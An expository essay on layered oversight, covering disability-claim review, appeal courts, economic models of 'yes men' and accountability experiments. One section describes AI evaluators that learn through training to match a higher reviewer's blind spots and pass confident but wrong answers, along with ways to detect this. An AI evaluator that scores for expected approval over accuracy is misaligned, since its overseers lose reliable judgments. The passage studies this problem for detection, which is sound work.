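# Layered Oversight and Reviewers Who Decide to Avoid Being Overruled

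## Layered review and the gap between being upheld and being right

In layered oversight, one reviewer judges a case and another checks the judgment. Appeal courts check trial judges, auditors check the moderators who remove posts from social media, and AI models now check the grading done by other AI models. The purpose is to catch mistakes. But a first reviewer who knows that a check may follow has to consider both which decision is right and which decision the checker will accept. These are usually the same decision, but they sometimes differ.

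In the United States, state agencies make the initial decision on whether an applicant for disability benefits is too disabled to work, and federal quality reviewers check many of the approvals before any benefits are paid. A state examiner might read the medical records of a 52-year-old warehouse worker with a damaged back and believe the claim is valid, but expect the federal reviewers to send back an approval because they have recently sent back several like it. A returned file means more work for her and may make her office look bad. Denials seldom come back, so denying the claim seems safer to her even though she thinks approving it is right.

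This examiner is invented, and it is uncertain how many real ones resemble her. Tim Moore, a former examiner in North Carolina, describes much the same pressure in *Do Disability Examiners make bad decisions, or do Social Security Judges?* He recalls that nearly all the files that came back were approvals, and that "the effect was that approvals were suppressed." This is one man's memory, and Moore now represents claimants. *Disability Determination Services Disability Decisions* (2008), a report by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, was more reassuring. After a television report alleged a "culture to deny" claims, investigators interviewed 255 current and 132 former employees of the state agencies. They concluded that the weight of the evidence did not support the allegation, and every current employee told them that nobody had encouraged denials. However, about a quarter of those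 interviewed said that federal quality review influenced how they handled claims. An examiner can feel that influence even if her supervisor never mentions it, so the interviews neither confirm the invented case nor rule it out.

### Terms

A lower reviewer is the person or system that judges a case first and whose judgment someone else may check. A higher reviewer can overturn or grade that judgment. In the example, the state examiner is the lower reviewer and the federal quality reviewer is the higher reviewer. The roles are relative, so a judge who hears appeals from rejected applicants is a higher reviewer to the examiner and a lower reviewer to the council that hears appeals from the judge. A reversal occurs when a higher reviewer replaces or rejects a lower reviewer's decision.

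A lower reviewer whose decision is reversed may still have been right. According to the Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* for fiscal year 2024, federal reviewers completed about 358,000 checks of favourable decisions, including just over half of all new approvals. They returned about 14,700 files, which led to about 5,700 reversals. Applicants can appeal, and the agency expects only about 3,200 of those reversals to survive all appeals. Later reviewers will probably undo more than four in ten.

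We can't conclude that the examiners were right in those cases, because judges on appeal often see evidence that the examiner never had. In one sample from the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration found that hearing judges' approval rate dropped from 46 to 31 percent when all evidence added after the state agency's final decision was removed from the folders, so a good part of the apparent disagreement came from examiners and judges reading different files.

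Ground truth would settle the matter. It is the correct answer to a case, established independently of what any reviewer in the chain thinks. For some tasks it is easy to establish. A calculation can be checked, and the answer to a planted case (a test case mixed unannounced into ordinary work) is known from the start. For disability claims it is hard to establish and partly a matter of judgment, since nobody can directly observe whether a person could hold down a job.

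Organisations therefore tend to fall back on an agreement score, which rates reviewers by how often a higher reviewer or a consensus agrees with them. Such scores depend heavily on whose agreement counts. When the SSA Office of the Inspector General did its interviews, the state agencies had a "net accuracy rate" of 97 percent, while 62 percent of the cases that went to appeal ended in a reversal. The accuracy rate came from federal quality reviewers, who sampled both approvals and denials. The appeals came from applicants who had been denied and thought it worth continuing, and they went to judges who could take new evidence. Neither number measures whether the decisions were actually correct. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals also tracks two such measures. The Board checks a random sample of its draft decisions for types of error it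 has defined itself, and it monitors what happens to its decisions when veterans appeal them to a court.

Review-proofing is the practice of shaping a judgment, or its presentation, to survive the next review rather than to be correct. When judges do it, it is usually called appellate-proofing. The invented examiner would be review-proofing if she denied the claim. The practice can also change only the record and not the outcome. The Social Security Advisory Board's *Charting the Future of Social Security's Disability Programs* (2001) reports that many hearing judges said they were sometimes reluctant to cross-examine a claimant as closely as they thought they should, because the transcript might make them look biased on appeal. They may well have reached the same decision anyway, but with less information than they wanted.

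### Why organisations add layers

The case for review is still strong. A second reader catches some of what the first one missed, particularly if the organisation sends doubtful cases for review. The Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, the text of the governing statute, requires the agency to check at least half of the approvals for insurance benefits before payment, choosing, as far as it can, those most likely to be incorrect. The agency estimates lifetime savings of $919 million from its 2024 checks, which cost $74 million. That estimate leaves out any gain from examiners working more carefully because of the feedback.

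Layers of review also make decisions more consistent. In fiscal year 2000, state agencies approved 65 percent of disability insurance claims in New Hampshire and 31 percent in Texas. The Social Security Advisory Board argued that the programme's fairness was open to question as long as such differences went unexplained. Some of the gap surely reflected different populations, but an applicant in Texas could still reasonably ask whether the same file would have succeeded elsewhere. A common reviewer is one way to make sure that the same file gets the same result in every state.

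Companies that moderate online content have the same concern on a much larger scale. In 2018 Ellen Silver, then a vice president at Facebook, described three layers of review in which moderators judged posts, auditors checked a sample of the moderators' decisions each week, and other staff audited the auditors. Silver wrote in *Hard Questions* that, ideally, two people reviewing the same posts "would always make the same decision." Such consistency is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two moderators who misunderstand a slur in the same way can agree every time and still be wrong.

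Another reason for layered review, which has less to do with error rates, is that people who lose a case want someone other than the original decision-maker to look at it. Legal systems treat this as a right. A US applicant who disagrees with a disability decision can demand a hearing and then go to court. Many people would object to giving a single official the last word, even if the extra layers corrected nothing.

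The Social Security Administration also keeps adjusting its review process. On 27 November 2026, it revised its instructions on "probability of reversal" so that federal quality reviewers would apply them more consistently, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Updates Program Policy Instructions on Dissolutions and Disability Reviews* (2026).

### Four behaviours that look alike

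Suppose a year after federal review begins, examiners approve fewer claims and reviewers send fewer files back. At least four different things could have caused this, though the agency's managers will be tempted to call it a success.

The examiners may have learned from the reviewers. A federal reviewer who has seen thousands of files from many states knows things that an examiner in one office does not, such as which test results predict a recovery. If an examiner reads the reviewer's explanation, finds it persuasive and judges the next file differently, she has improved, and she now agrees with the reviewer because both are closer to the truth.

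Reviewers may instead be following binding rules. State examiners and federal quality reviewers must both apply the agency's operations manual, while hearing judges are bound only by the statute and published regulations and rulings. An examiner who denies a claim because the manual says so is doing her job, even if she thinks the manual is mistaken. Her decision is correct by definition if the question is what the manual requires, but it may be wrong if the question is whether the applicant can work. The same goes for a trial judge who applies a precedent she would not have chosen.

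The examiners may instead be working less because someone else will catch their mistakes. A tired examiner with forty open files might skim the records and deny whatever looks weak. This is a problem of effort, which differs from shading a decision one has thought through. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) models a chain in which an analyst chooses how hard to work before others revise the result. The analyst can slack but cannot alter the report after seeing the evidence, so the model covers laziness under review but not review-proofing.

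The remaining possibility is review-proofing, in which the examiner has done the work and formed a view but departs from it or embellishes it because of what she expects the reviewer to do.

Real people mix these. Some of the examiners interviewed in 2008 said that federal oversight made them apply the rules more carefully. A larger group, 14 percent of current examiners and 20 percent of former ones, said they did more to develop and document the kinds of claims reviewers tended to select. Others said that when a file came back, they just did what they were told. The extra documentation is hard to classify. Another medical report may help the examiner get the answer right, or it may only help defend a decision she has already made, and the file will look the same either way.

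### How to tell them apart

The behaviours look alike in any single file, so the evidence has to come from patterns across many files. Four comparisons help distinguish them, and each behaviour should produce different results.

| | Review becomes more likely | A reviewer with different leanings takes over | Errors that the reviewer looks for, and errors that nobody checks | Accuracy of the first decision |
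|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Little change in the case at hand | Lessons persist | Both fall | Rises |
| Following binding rules | No change | No change until the rule changes | Both depend on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Working less | Care drops | No consistent direction | Checked errors rise most | Falls |
| Review-proofing | Decisions move toward what the reviewer accepts | Decisions move with the new reviewer | Checked errors fall, unchecked errors may rise | Falls where the reviewer is wrong |

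The chance of review is often the easiest thing to observe, because organisations change it for their own reasons. In October 1981 the Social Security Administration began reviewing a sample of approvals from the hearing judges and offices with the highest approval rates. This gave judges near the top, but not those in the middle, a reason to approve fewer claims. If only the judges near the top had changed their habits, ordinary learning would have been a poor explanation. But a response to the chance of review does not by itself establish review-proofing, since people who expect a check may take more care.

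The direction in which an examiner's decisions shift is more revealing. An examiner who is only being more careful should approve some claims she would have denied and deny some she would have approved. If her approvals rise under a lenient reviewer and fall under a strict one, while the rules and the mix of claims stay the same, she is probably responding to the reviewer. The remaining innocent explanation is that she respects the strict reviewer's opinion and treats it as evidence. In that case, the change should last after the reviewer leaves and appear in files that no one will check.

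Most review is uneven, which makes it possible to compare reviewed errors with unreviewed ones. The statute sets a quota for checking disability approvals but none for denials, although the agency also checks a small sample of both. An examiner who is learning should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, while one who is protecting herself should make fewer wrongful approvals and possibly more wrongful denials.

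There is no good substitute for measuring accuracy against ground truth. Reversal rates are inadequate because they can also fall when reviewers mechanically defer and their agreement becomes, in Ye's phrase, "a rubber stamp." For example, rejected disability applicants can ask a second examiner to reconsider. Nearly half of these requests succeeded in 1959, about one in three by the 1970s, and 15 percent by 2001. This decline is consistent with better first decisions, but also with second examiners growing more deferential or first examiners learning what their colleagues would approve.

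If the higher reviewer is usually right, a lower reviewer who only predicts the higher reviewer's decisions will usually be right too. Review-proofing can therefore raise average accuracy and do harm only when the higher reviewer is wrong, which is when an independent first opinion is most valuable. An overall improvement in accuracy does not rule out review-proofing.

### Where AI evaluators fit

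An AI evaluator is an AI model that scores, criticises or checks the work of another model or a person. Developers use evaluators because people cannot read everything that AI models produce. In a typical chain, a model answers a question, an evaluator scores the answer, and a person or a second evaluator, known as a meta-judge, grades the score. The first evaluator is a lower reviewer, like the disability examiner.

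An evaluator can learn to repeat a higher reviewer's mistakes without wanting to please anyone, forming a belief about the reviewer, or weighing honesty against approval. During training, a developer runs the evaluator on many examples and adjusts its internal settings so that outputs that earn good grades become more likely. Suppose a higher reviewer judges 90 of 100 answers correctly but passes the other 10, which are wrong but written in a confident tone. An evaluator that judges all 100 correctly will agree with the reviewer 90 times, while one with the same weakness for a confident tone will agree 100 times. If agreement earns the good grades, training will favour the second evaluator, although it is less accurate.

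Human organisations can get the same result without any dishonesty. An agency that promotes the examiners with the fewest returned files will, after some years, have senior examiners who sincerely agree with the quality office. In both settings, selection shapes the judgments, and "review-proofing" refers to that effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

An evaluator that acquired the reviewer's blind spot in training may give the same score whether or not a check will follow, so varying the chance of review might not reveal the problem. Comparing its scores with ground truth still would, and so would training a second copy under a reviewer with different leanings. Unlike people who study courts or benefit offices, developers can give the same evaluator the same case twice, change only what it is told about who will check the score, and compare the answers.

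## When paying reviewers for agreement rewards accuracy and when it rewards conformity

An organisation that keeps agreement scores may base its reviewers' pay or promotion on them. This can work if the higher reviewer usually gets cases right, because a lower reviewer who works carefully will then match her more often than one who guesses, so a bonus for matching indirectly rewards care. But the bonus can reward conformity instead when the lower reviewer can match her without being right.

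Economists have mostly studied this problem in firms, with a boss as the higher reviewer and a worker as the lower one.

### Prendergast's "yes men"

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that a boss can create conformity by trying to make a worker work harder. The boss wants to know some quantity, such as the likely cost of a project. The worker can investigate, but the boss can't see how hard he tries, and nobody will learn the true figure in time to base his pay on it. She has a rough estimate of her own. If the worker investigates properly, his estimate will tend to be closer to hers, because he and the boss are estimating the same thing. She therefore pays him more the closer his estimate is to hers.

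The worker also picks up hints about what the boss thinks. As Prat (2005) summarises the result in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, the worker uses what he knows about the boss's information to bias his report toward it. The bonus gives him enough reason to do this even if he isn't timid or fond of flattery.

The boss could pay a flat salary instead. The worker would then have no reason to slant his report, but he would also have no reason to investigate beyond the minimum. Prendergast showed that firms may still give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. He also argued that the incentive to conform tends to centralise decisions.

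### The bridge and the rumour

Suppose a city manager sends an engineer to estimate the cost of repairing a bridge. The engineer's estimate is s and the manager's is m, both in millions of dollars. Each equals the true cost plus a random error. The engineer also hears a rumour that the manager's estimate is r, where r equals m plus another random error. The three errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve centred on zero with a variance (average squared size) of 1. Before anyone looked at the bridge, every cost was equally plausible (a flat prior).

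To estimate the true cost, the engineer should weight each piece of information by one divided by the variance of its error. The error in his own finding, s, has variance 1. The error in the rumour, r, has variance 2, because it includes the manager's error as well as the rumour's own. The weights are therefore in the ratio 2 to 1, and the best estimate of the cost is 2/3 s + 1/3 r.

If he wants to match the manager, he weights each piece of information by how close it tends to be to m. The rumour differs from m with variance 1. His own finding differs from m with variance 2, because the difference includes both his error and hers. The weights therefore swap, and his best estimate of m is 1/3 s + 2/3 r.

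Suppose the true cost is 10, the engineer finds 9, the manager believes 11, and her rumoured estimate is 12. The engineer's best estimate of the cost is 10 and his best guess of the manager's estimate is 11, both correct. If he reports his finding of 9, she can average it with her own 11 and arrive at 10. If he reports 11, she sees that they agree and budgets too much.

Real errors would rarely cancel so exactly. The table gives averages over many such bridges. Its last column assumes that the manager knows how the engineer forms his report and combines it with her own estimate as well as she can.

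| Engineer's report | Average squared gap from the manager's estimate | Average squared error about the true cost | Average squared error of the manager's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own finding, s | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| His best estimate of the cost, 2/3 s + 1/3 r | 1 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| His best match to the manager, 1/3 s + 2/3 r | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |

When the engineer switches from estimating the cost to matching the manager, his mean squared error about the truth rises from 2/3 to 1, the same as if he had ignored the rumour. The rumour contains useful information about the bridge, but the bonus makes him rely on it so heavily that he gains no accuracy from it.

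The manager loses more than this suggests. On her own, she would have a mean squared error of 1. An engineer who reports his finding cuts that to 1/2, but one who tries to match her estimate cuts it only to 5/6, so she loses two-thirds of the inspection's value. Yet the gap between their estimates is smallest when he tries to match hers, so a manager who watched only the agreement score would think her engineers had improved.

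Without the rumour, the engineer's best guess of m is s, so he earns the most by reporting his honest finding. In this example, agreement pay gives him no reason to misreport as long as he knows nothing about the manager's estimate beyond what he can infer from the bridge itself.

A rumour does more damage when it is more accurate. If its error has variance v, an engineer who wants the truth gives it a weight of 1/(2 + v), and one who wants to match the manager gives it twice that. With a vague rumour (v = 8), the weights are 10 and 20 percent, a fairly harmless difference. If he knows her estimate exactly (v = 0), he should give it a weight of 50 percent, but the bonus leads him to repeat it and ignore his own inspection.

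The rumour also weakens the bonus as a reward for effort. Suppose a careful inspection reduces the variance of the engineer's error from 2 to 1. Without a rumour, this reduces the average squared gap between his report and the manager's estimate from 3 to 2. With the rumour, the gap falls only from 3/4 to 2/3, a twelfth as much, so the manager would have to pay twelve times the rate to make care equally worthwhile. Starting from the original example, the engineer gains four times as much by halving the variance of the rumour's error as by halving the variance of his own.

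A manager in this position should keep her opinion to herself until the report is in, but *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these bosses' own superiors judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. A manager whose engineers keep contradicting her looks incompetent to the people above her, so she tells the engineers what she thinks. This explanation is speculative, and the post also offers another, that bosses want to display dominance. But if the first explanation is right, adding a layer of review could make the leak of opinions worse, because the middle reviewer has her own reason to want agreement from below.

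Prendergast and Topel (1993) warned in *Favoritism in Organizations* that checking supervisors' decisions to curb favouritism can itself create yes-men. They argued that firms would therefore often do better with blunter measures, such as pay that depends less on performance and bureaucratic rules for handing out rewards.

Workers may conform even without a particular boss to imitate. In *Yes Men in Tournaments* (Cummins and Nyman, 2013), employees gather information for an investment decision and compete for a prize awarded by rank. The competition can lead them to make decisions that agree too much with preconceived notions.

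### Integrity contracts

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that a firm must choose between effort and honesty. They showed that under an optimal contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. The firm then achieves the first best, the outcome it would choose if it could observe the worker's effort and information directly.

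The bridge example shows how this can be possible. The engineer's single number both informs the manager and determines his bonus. Suppose the manager instead asks him what he found and what he has heard about her estimate. She then works out 1/3 s + 2/3 r herself and pays him according to how close the result comes to m. He no longer has a reason to shade his finding, because her formula already makes that adjustment, and she can use the unshaded finding for the budget. Taking care still raises his bonus, because a more accurate finding is a better guide to m. If she has to pay a much higher rate to make care worthwhile, she can lower his fixed salary to compensate.

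This two-question contract depends on demanding assumptions. The manager has to know how reliable each source of information is. If she thinks the rumour is vague when the engineer knows her estimate exactly, her formula gives the rumour too little weight, and he can earn more by stating her estimate in answer to both questions. She also has to commit to the estimate she held before she read his report. Otherwise she could change it to save on the bonus, or he could earn more by persuading her to change it.

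The engineer must have no stake in whether the repair goes ahead and must be able to tolerate larger swings in pay. He must also be willing to admit that he has been listening to gossip about his boss.

Even if all of this holds, the contract gives him only a weak reason to be honest. Suppose again that he finds 9 and hears 12. The formula produces 11, but it would also produce 11 if he claimed to have found and heard 11, so he loses nothing by lying. The manager cannot fix this with any other payment based on his answers and her estimate. An engineer who really found and heard 11 would have the same expectations about m, so any such payment would give both engineers the same incentives. The contract therefore relies on engineers telling the truth when a lie would gain them nothing, and one who dislikes contradicting his boss might lie.

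So a firm can avoid Prendergast's trade-off, though it may need to know a great deal to do so. Glover observes in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* that even simple models of a boss and a worker can produce complicated optimal contracts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) covers contracts that reward several respondents, such as peer reviewers, for reporting their beliefs honestly even though nobody can verify any single report. For an ordinary office, hiding the higher reviewer's opinion is much simpler, and it removes the distortion completely in the bridge example.

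### Paying for effort when review can change the result

In Prendergast's model, the boss compares the worker's report with her own estimate. In layered oversight, the higher reviewer also replaces reports she thinks are wrong, which affects how much an organisation can learn about the first reviewer's effort from the final result. Ye worked out this effect in July 2026 for cases with only two possible answers.

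Two numbers are enough to describe the review. The preservation rate, S, is the probability that the final decision is correct when the first decision was correct. The repair rate, R, is the probability that the final decision is correct when the first decision was wrong. S and R are unrelated to the s and r of the bridge. The organisation can't see whether the analyst who makes the first decision works hard, but it can pay him a bonus either when the final decision proves correct or when it agrees with his.

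Let a be the probability that the first report is correct. The final decision can be correct because a correct report survived or because review repaired a wrong one, so:

Probability that the final decision is correct = aS + (1 − a)R

The final decision can agree with the first report because a correct report survived or because review failed to repair a wrong one, so:

Probability of agreement = aS + (1 − a)(1 − R)

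Effort matters only because it raises a. If it raises a by Δ, the probability of a correct final decision rises by Δ(S − R), and the probability of agreement rises by Δ(S + R − 1). The analyst's expected gain from working hard is the bonus multiplied by the increase in the probability of earning it. Provided both increases are positive, rewarding agreement gives at least as strong an incentive as rewarding final correctness when S + R − 1 ≥ S − R, which simplifies to R ≥ 1/2.

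Suppose that the first report is correct 80 percent of the time when the analyst is careful and 60 percent when he isn't, and that review preserves 95 percent of correct reports.

| Repair rate | Bonus depends on | Success if careful | Success if careless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0.3 | Correct final decision | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| R = 0.3 | Agreement | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| R = 0.7 | Correct final decision | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
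| R = 0.7 | Agreement | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |

If being careful costs the analyst the equivalent of $13 per case, the bonus has to be at least $100 when the gap is 0.13 and $260 when it is 0.05. An organisation with weak review should therefore pay for correct final decisions, if it can eventually find out which ones were correct, and one with strong review should pay for agreement.

When review is strong, the final decision will probably be right even if the analyst was lazy, so a correct decision is little evidence that he was careful. His agreement with the final decision is strong evidence, because reviewers tend to overturn a lazy analyst's mistakes. When review is weak, most of those mistakes survive and count as agreement, so agreement is poor evidence of care.

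Review is weakest when it is a rubber stamp, with S = 1 and R = 0. Then S + R − 1 = 0, and the analyst collects the agreement bonus whether or not he works, so a perfect agreement score contains no information. When review always reaches the truth, both rates equal 1. Rewarding the analyst for final correctness then gives him no reason to work, but agreement shows whether his report was right.

A bonus for agreement can even penalise careful work. If a biased higher reviewer overturns 40 percent of correct reports but only 20 percent of wrong ones, S is 0.6, R is 0.2, and S + R − 1 is −0.2. The analyst then agrees with the final decision 60 percent of the time when he is right and 80 percent of the time when he is wrong.

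Ye's analysis also applies to people who receive no bonus. A judge who cares only that the final outcome is just has the same incentive as an analyst with a bonus for correct final decisions, so she too has less reason to work hard as appeals get better at repairing mistakes. Feess and Sarel describe a debate among economists about this. The usual view is that judges work harder to avoid errors because they fear a reversal will damage their reputation. Chopard and colleagues argued in 2014 that judges who want the right outcome may instead let the appeal court correct their mistakes, much as people take less care over spelling when they rely on autocorrect.

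Longer chains of review make the contrast sharper. Ye calculated an example in which the analyst's report is correct 65 percent of the time with effort and 55 percent without, and each later reviewer sees only the previous decision and some fresh evidence. With one reviewer, the repair rate is 0.31 and the gap for final correctness is 0.057, against 0.018 for agreement. With the third reviewer, the repair rate passes one half and agreement becomes the stronger incentive. By the tenth, the gap for final correctness has shrunk to 0.007. Going from three reviewers to ten raises the accuracy of the final decision only from 70 to 73 percent. An organisation that adds layers and keeps paying everyone for good final outcomes could therefore remove most of the first reviewer's incentive to make an effort and gain little accuracy.

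An organisation has to estimate R to apply the R ≥ 1/2 rule, and it can't do that from reversal rates alone. Federal reviewers reversed about 1.6 percent of the favourable disability decisions they checked in fiscal year 2024. This example assumes for simplicity that every reversal was right. If 2 percent of the decisions had been wrong, the repair rate would be 0.8, and agreement would be a good basis for rewards. If 10 percent had been wrong, the repair rate would be 0.16, and agreement would mostly show that nobody had noticed the mistakes. Ye suggests estimating both rates from a sample of cases in which the truth eventually comes out. But an organisation that knows both the truth and the first report can do better by paying directly for correct first reports, as in audits against known answers. In the example with the $13 cost, the gap is then the full 0.20, and a bonus of $65 is enough.

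Because Ye's analyst cannot alter his report, the model sets aside the problem that Prendergast addressed. Suppose he could alter it, and that in the R = 0.7 example a colleague told him which answer had a 90 percent chance of surviving review. He could file that answer without opening the case, whereas careful and honest work would match the final decision only 82 percent of the time. The agreement bonus, which the R ≥ 1/2 rule recommends here, would then pay him more for following the tip than for investigating. When review is strong, agreement is a good basis for rewarding effort, but only if the lower reviewer has no easier way to predict the higher reviewer's decision than investigating the case.

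### Reviewers who want to look able

Many reviewers get no bonus for agreement but want the people who decide on promotions to think they have good judgment. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models the effect of this motive on honesty. An expert receives some evidence and makes a report, and an evaluator then judges the expert's ability by comparing the report with the truth. The paper shows that, except in special cases, the expert does not fully reveal the evidence, even though the truth comes out. In the examples it concentrates on, experts shade their reports toward what everyone already expected, because an evaluator is likely to attribute an extreme prediction to poor information.

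Their simplest case has two possible answers. Suppose an expert's evidence points to the right answer 70 percent of the time, and everyone initially thinks that answer A has an 80 percent chance of being right. An expert whose evidence points to B should still think that A is more likely, at about 63 percent. If the evaluator takes reports at face value, the expert has a better chance of looking accurate by saying A, so the evaluator never learns about the evidence for B. With a single expert this may do little harm, since A is still more likely. But if two experts independently have evidence for B, then B is more likely than A, at about 58 percent, and an evaluator who hears both of them say A won't know that.

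Prat found that the harm from conformity can depend on what the evaluator observes. In one example, an expert is equally likely to be able or poor, and the right answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An able expert always recognises a 1 but can only guess when the answer is 0, while a poor expert always guesses. Seeing evidence for 1 is therefore a sign of ability. If the evaluator sees both what the expert decided and whether it turned out well, every expert has a reason to choose 1 whatever the evidence, and the decision is right half the time. If the evaluator sees only whether the decision turned out well, experts do best by following their evidence, and they are right 5/8 of the time. This is a problem for layered oversight, because a higher reviewer can hardly check a decision without seeing it.

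The answer that makes a reviewer look able can also differ from the expected one. Levy (2005), in *Careerist judges and the appeals process*, modelled judges who want to look able and found that they contradict earlier decisions too often. In this model, earlier rulings suggest one answer to a case, and the judge also forms her own view, whose reliability only she knows. The losing party can pay to appeal, and an appeal reveals the right answer to whoever decides on promotions.

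Very able judges have good reason to trust their own views over precedent, so departing from precedent becomes a sign of ability, and less able judges copy it. If precedent is right 95 percent of the time, and a judge whose own readings are right 70 percent of the time disagrees with it in a particular case, the chance that she is right is only about 11 percent. Without appeals, a judge who cared only about the correct result would follow precedent unless her own readings were right more than 95 percent of the time. Levy's careerist judge would depart from it at 70 percent, because careerist judges start to contradict precedent at an ability of no more than 62.5 percent, however strong the precedent is. That figure depends on Levy's assumption that judges' abilities are spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent. Levy proved that careerist judges contradict precedent too often when appeals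 are costly enough or precedent is strong enough, and numerical calculations gave the same result in the other cases.

The same judges also dislike reversal. Levy derives this from their wish to look able, since a reversal shows that the judge was wrong. Losing parties appeal more often against rulings that contradict precedent, so a weak judge who contradicts it runs a high risk of being exposed, and the weakest judges follow precedent for that reason. Fear of reversal therefore reduces the showing-off but doesn't eliminate it.

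Levy found that judges contradict precedent even more when senior judges, who can tell for themselves whether a ruling was right, decide on promotions. A committee of outsiders learns the right answer only when someone appeals, which makes contradiction especially risky. Making precedent binding backfires because, if the higher court sometimes reverses correct rulings merely for departing from precedent, a reversal does less damage to a judge's reputation and weak judges become bolder.

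Levy's result shows that ambitious reviewers do not always conform, but it does not contradict Prendergast's. The appeal court in Levy's main model always finds the right answer, so a judge who wants to avoid reversal has a reason to decide correctly. In Prendergast's model, the boss makes mistakes, and the worker earns more by agreeing with them.

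## What people do when they know what their reviewer thinks

Prendergast's worker slants his report because his pay depends on agreeing with the boss. People also shift toward a listener's opinion when they risk only an awkward conversation. Psychologists have studied this in experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else.

### Three responses to an audience

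Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about affirmative action, the death penalty, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition fees at the University of California. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. The rest expected to explain their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. The experimenters described this person as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or gave no description.

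The order of the tasks also varied. Some participants wrote down their private thoughts before stating their positions, and others did so afterward. Trained coders scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. A participant who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and one who saw a conflict, for instance that some crimes seem to deserve death but courts make mistakes, scored 3.

The table shows the averages. Positions also run from 1 to 7, with higher numbers more liberal.

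| Expected listener | Position, thoughts written first | Position, stated first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (anonymous) | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote first, those expecting a liberal listener ended up 1.12 points more liberal than those expecting a conservative one. People who knew nothing about their listener stayed close to the anonymous group in their positions, but their thoughts became more complex, as if they were preparing for objections from either side.

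People who had already stated a position spent their effort defending it. They wrote simpler thoughts when they expected a discussion than when they were anonymous. Stating a position first did not by itself make thoughts simpler, since anonymous participants wrote thoughts of about the same complexity whether they stated their position before or after writing them.

People who stated their positions first hardly shifted toward the listener's views, even though they already knew the listener's politics. This surprised the experimenters, who had expected the shift to be almost automatic. It appeared only when people had time to think, and it extended to their private notes, where those expecting a liberal listener wrote down fewer conservative thoughts than the anonymous group did. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that participants had tried to see the issues from the listener's point of view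 and had partly adopted it. The change in their thoughts did not account for the whole shift, however, so some of it may have been for show.

This makes review-proofing harder to recognise than the invented example of the disability examiner suggests. She knows that she is departing from her own opinion, but many of these participants probably did not realise they were doing so. Tetlock told Beck (2017), a journalist, that people sometimes move toward an audience deliberately and sometimes without noticing. He calls some of these changes "elastic-band shifts" because people snap back once the audience has gone. A lasting change would look more like learning, but the 1989 experiment did not follow its participants long enough to show whether their changes lasted.

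The experiment also could not show whether anyone's judgment got better or worse. There is no ground truth about whether the death penalty is fair, and a complex argument can still lead to a wrong answer.

### When having to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on when accountability makes people more careful and self-critical in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*. They found that accountability has this effect mainly when people learn about it before forming an opinion and do not know what the audience thinks. The audience should also care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached a judgment than in the judgment itself, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask.

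The timing of accountability matters because people who have already made up their minds tend to look for justifications. Sluga's doctoral thesis, *Hour of Judgment*, describes an experiment Tetlock published in 1983 on the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to what one reads first. Accountability reduced the effect only in participants who knew before evaluating the evidence that they would be held accountable.

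The disability examiner meets several of these conditions. She knows from the start that someone may check her file, and the federal reviewer is well informed and entitled to ask questions. But she learns what the reviewer thinks from the files that come back to her office, so she is like a participant who knows the listener's politics.

Accountability can improve people's judgment under the right conditions. In a study of 376 people, Bocian and colleagues (2021) found that participants judged people they liked to be more moral, but not when they had to justify their judgments. Accountability can also make judgment worse. A chapter published by the National Academies lists experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to nearly useless information and were more easily persuaded by plausible but bad arguments. People who expect questions may want to show that they have considered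 everything, including information they should have ignored.

Professionals also respond to the people they answer to. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from real advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that their own "constituencies" would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

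Some of the more hopeful findings have not been replicated. An experiment published in 2009 found that accountability reduced loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, found no such effect in three experiments, the third of which closely copied the original with almost twice as many participants. Sluga also mentions a failed attempt to replicate the finding that accountability can make people commit further to a failing plan.

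In the largest test, *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026), 3,266 managers at a company rated 17,149 employees. In their preregistered analyses, the researchers found no evidence that accountability narrowed the rating gaps between White and minority employees. They thought a small sample or inattentive managers were unlikely to explain the result.

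These failures weaken the case for accountability as a general cure for bias. They are much weaker evidence about conformity, because none of the studies tested whether people move toward a view they know their reviewer holds.

### Explaining the process or answering for the result

Under process accountability, people have to explain how they reached a judgment, while under outcome accountability the reviewer looks at the result. The examiner is accountable for her process if a supervisor asks why she trusted one doctor's report over another's, and for outcomes if the supervisor only counts returned files.

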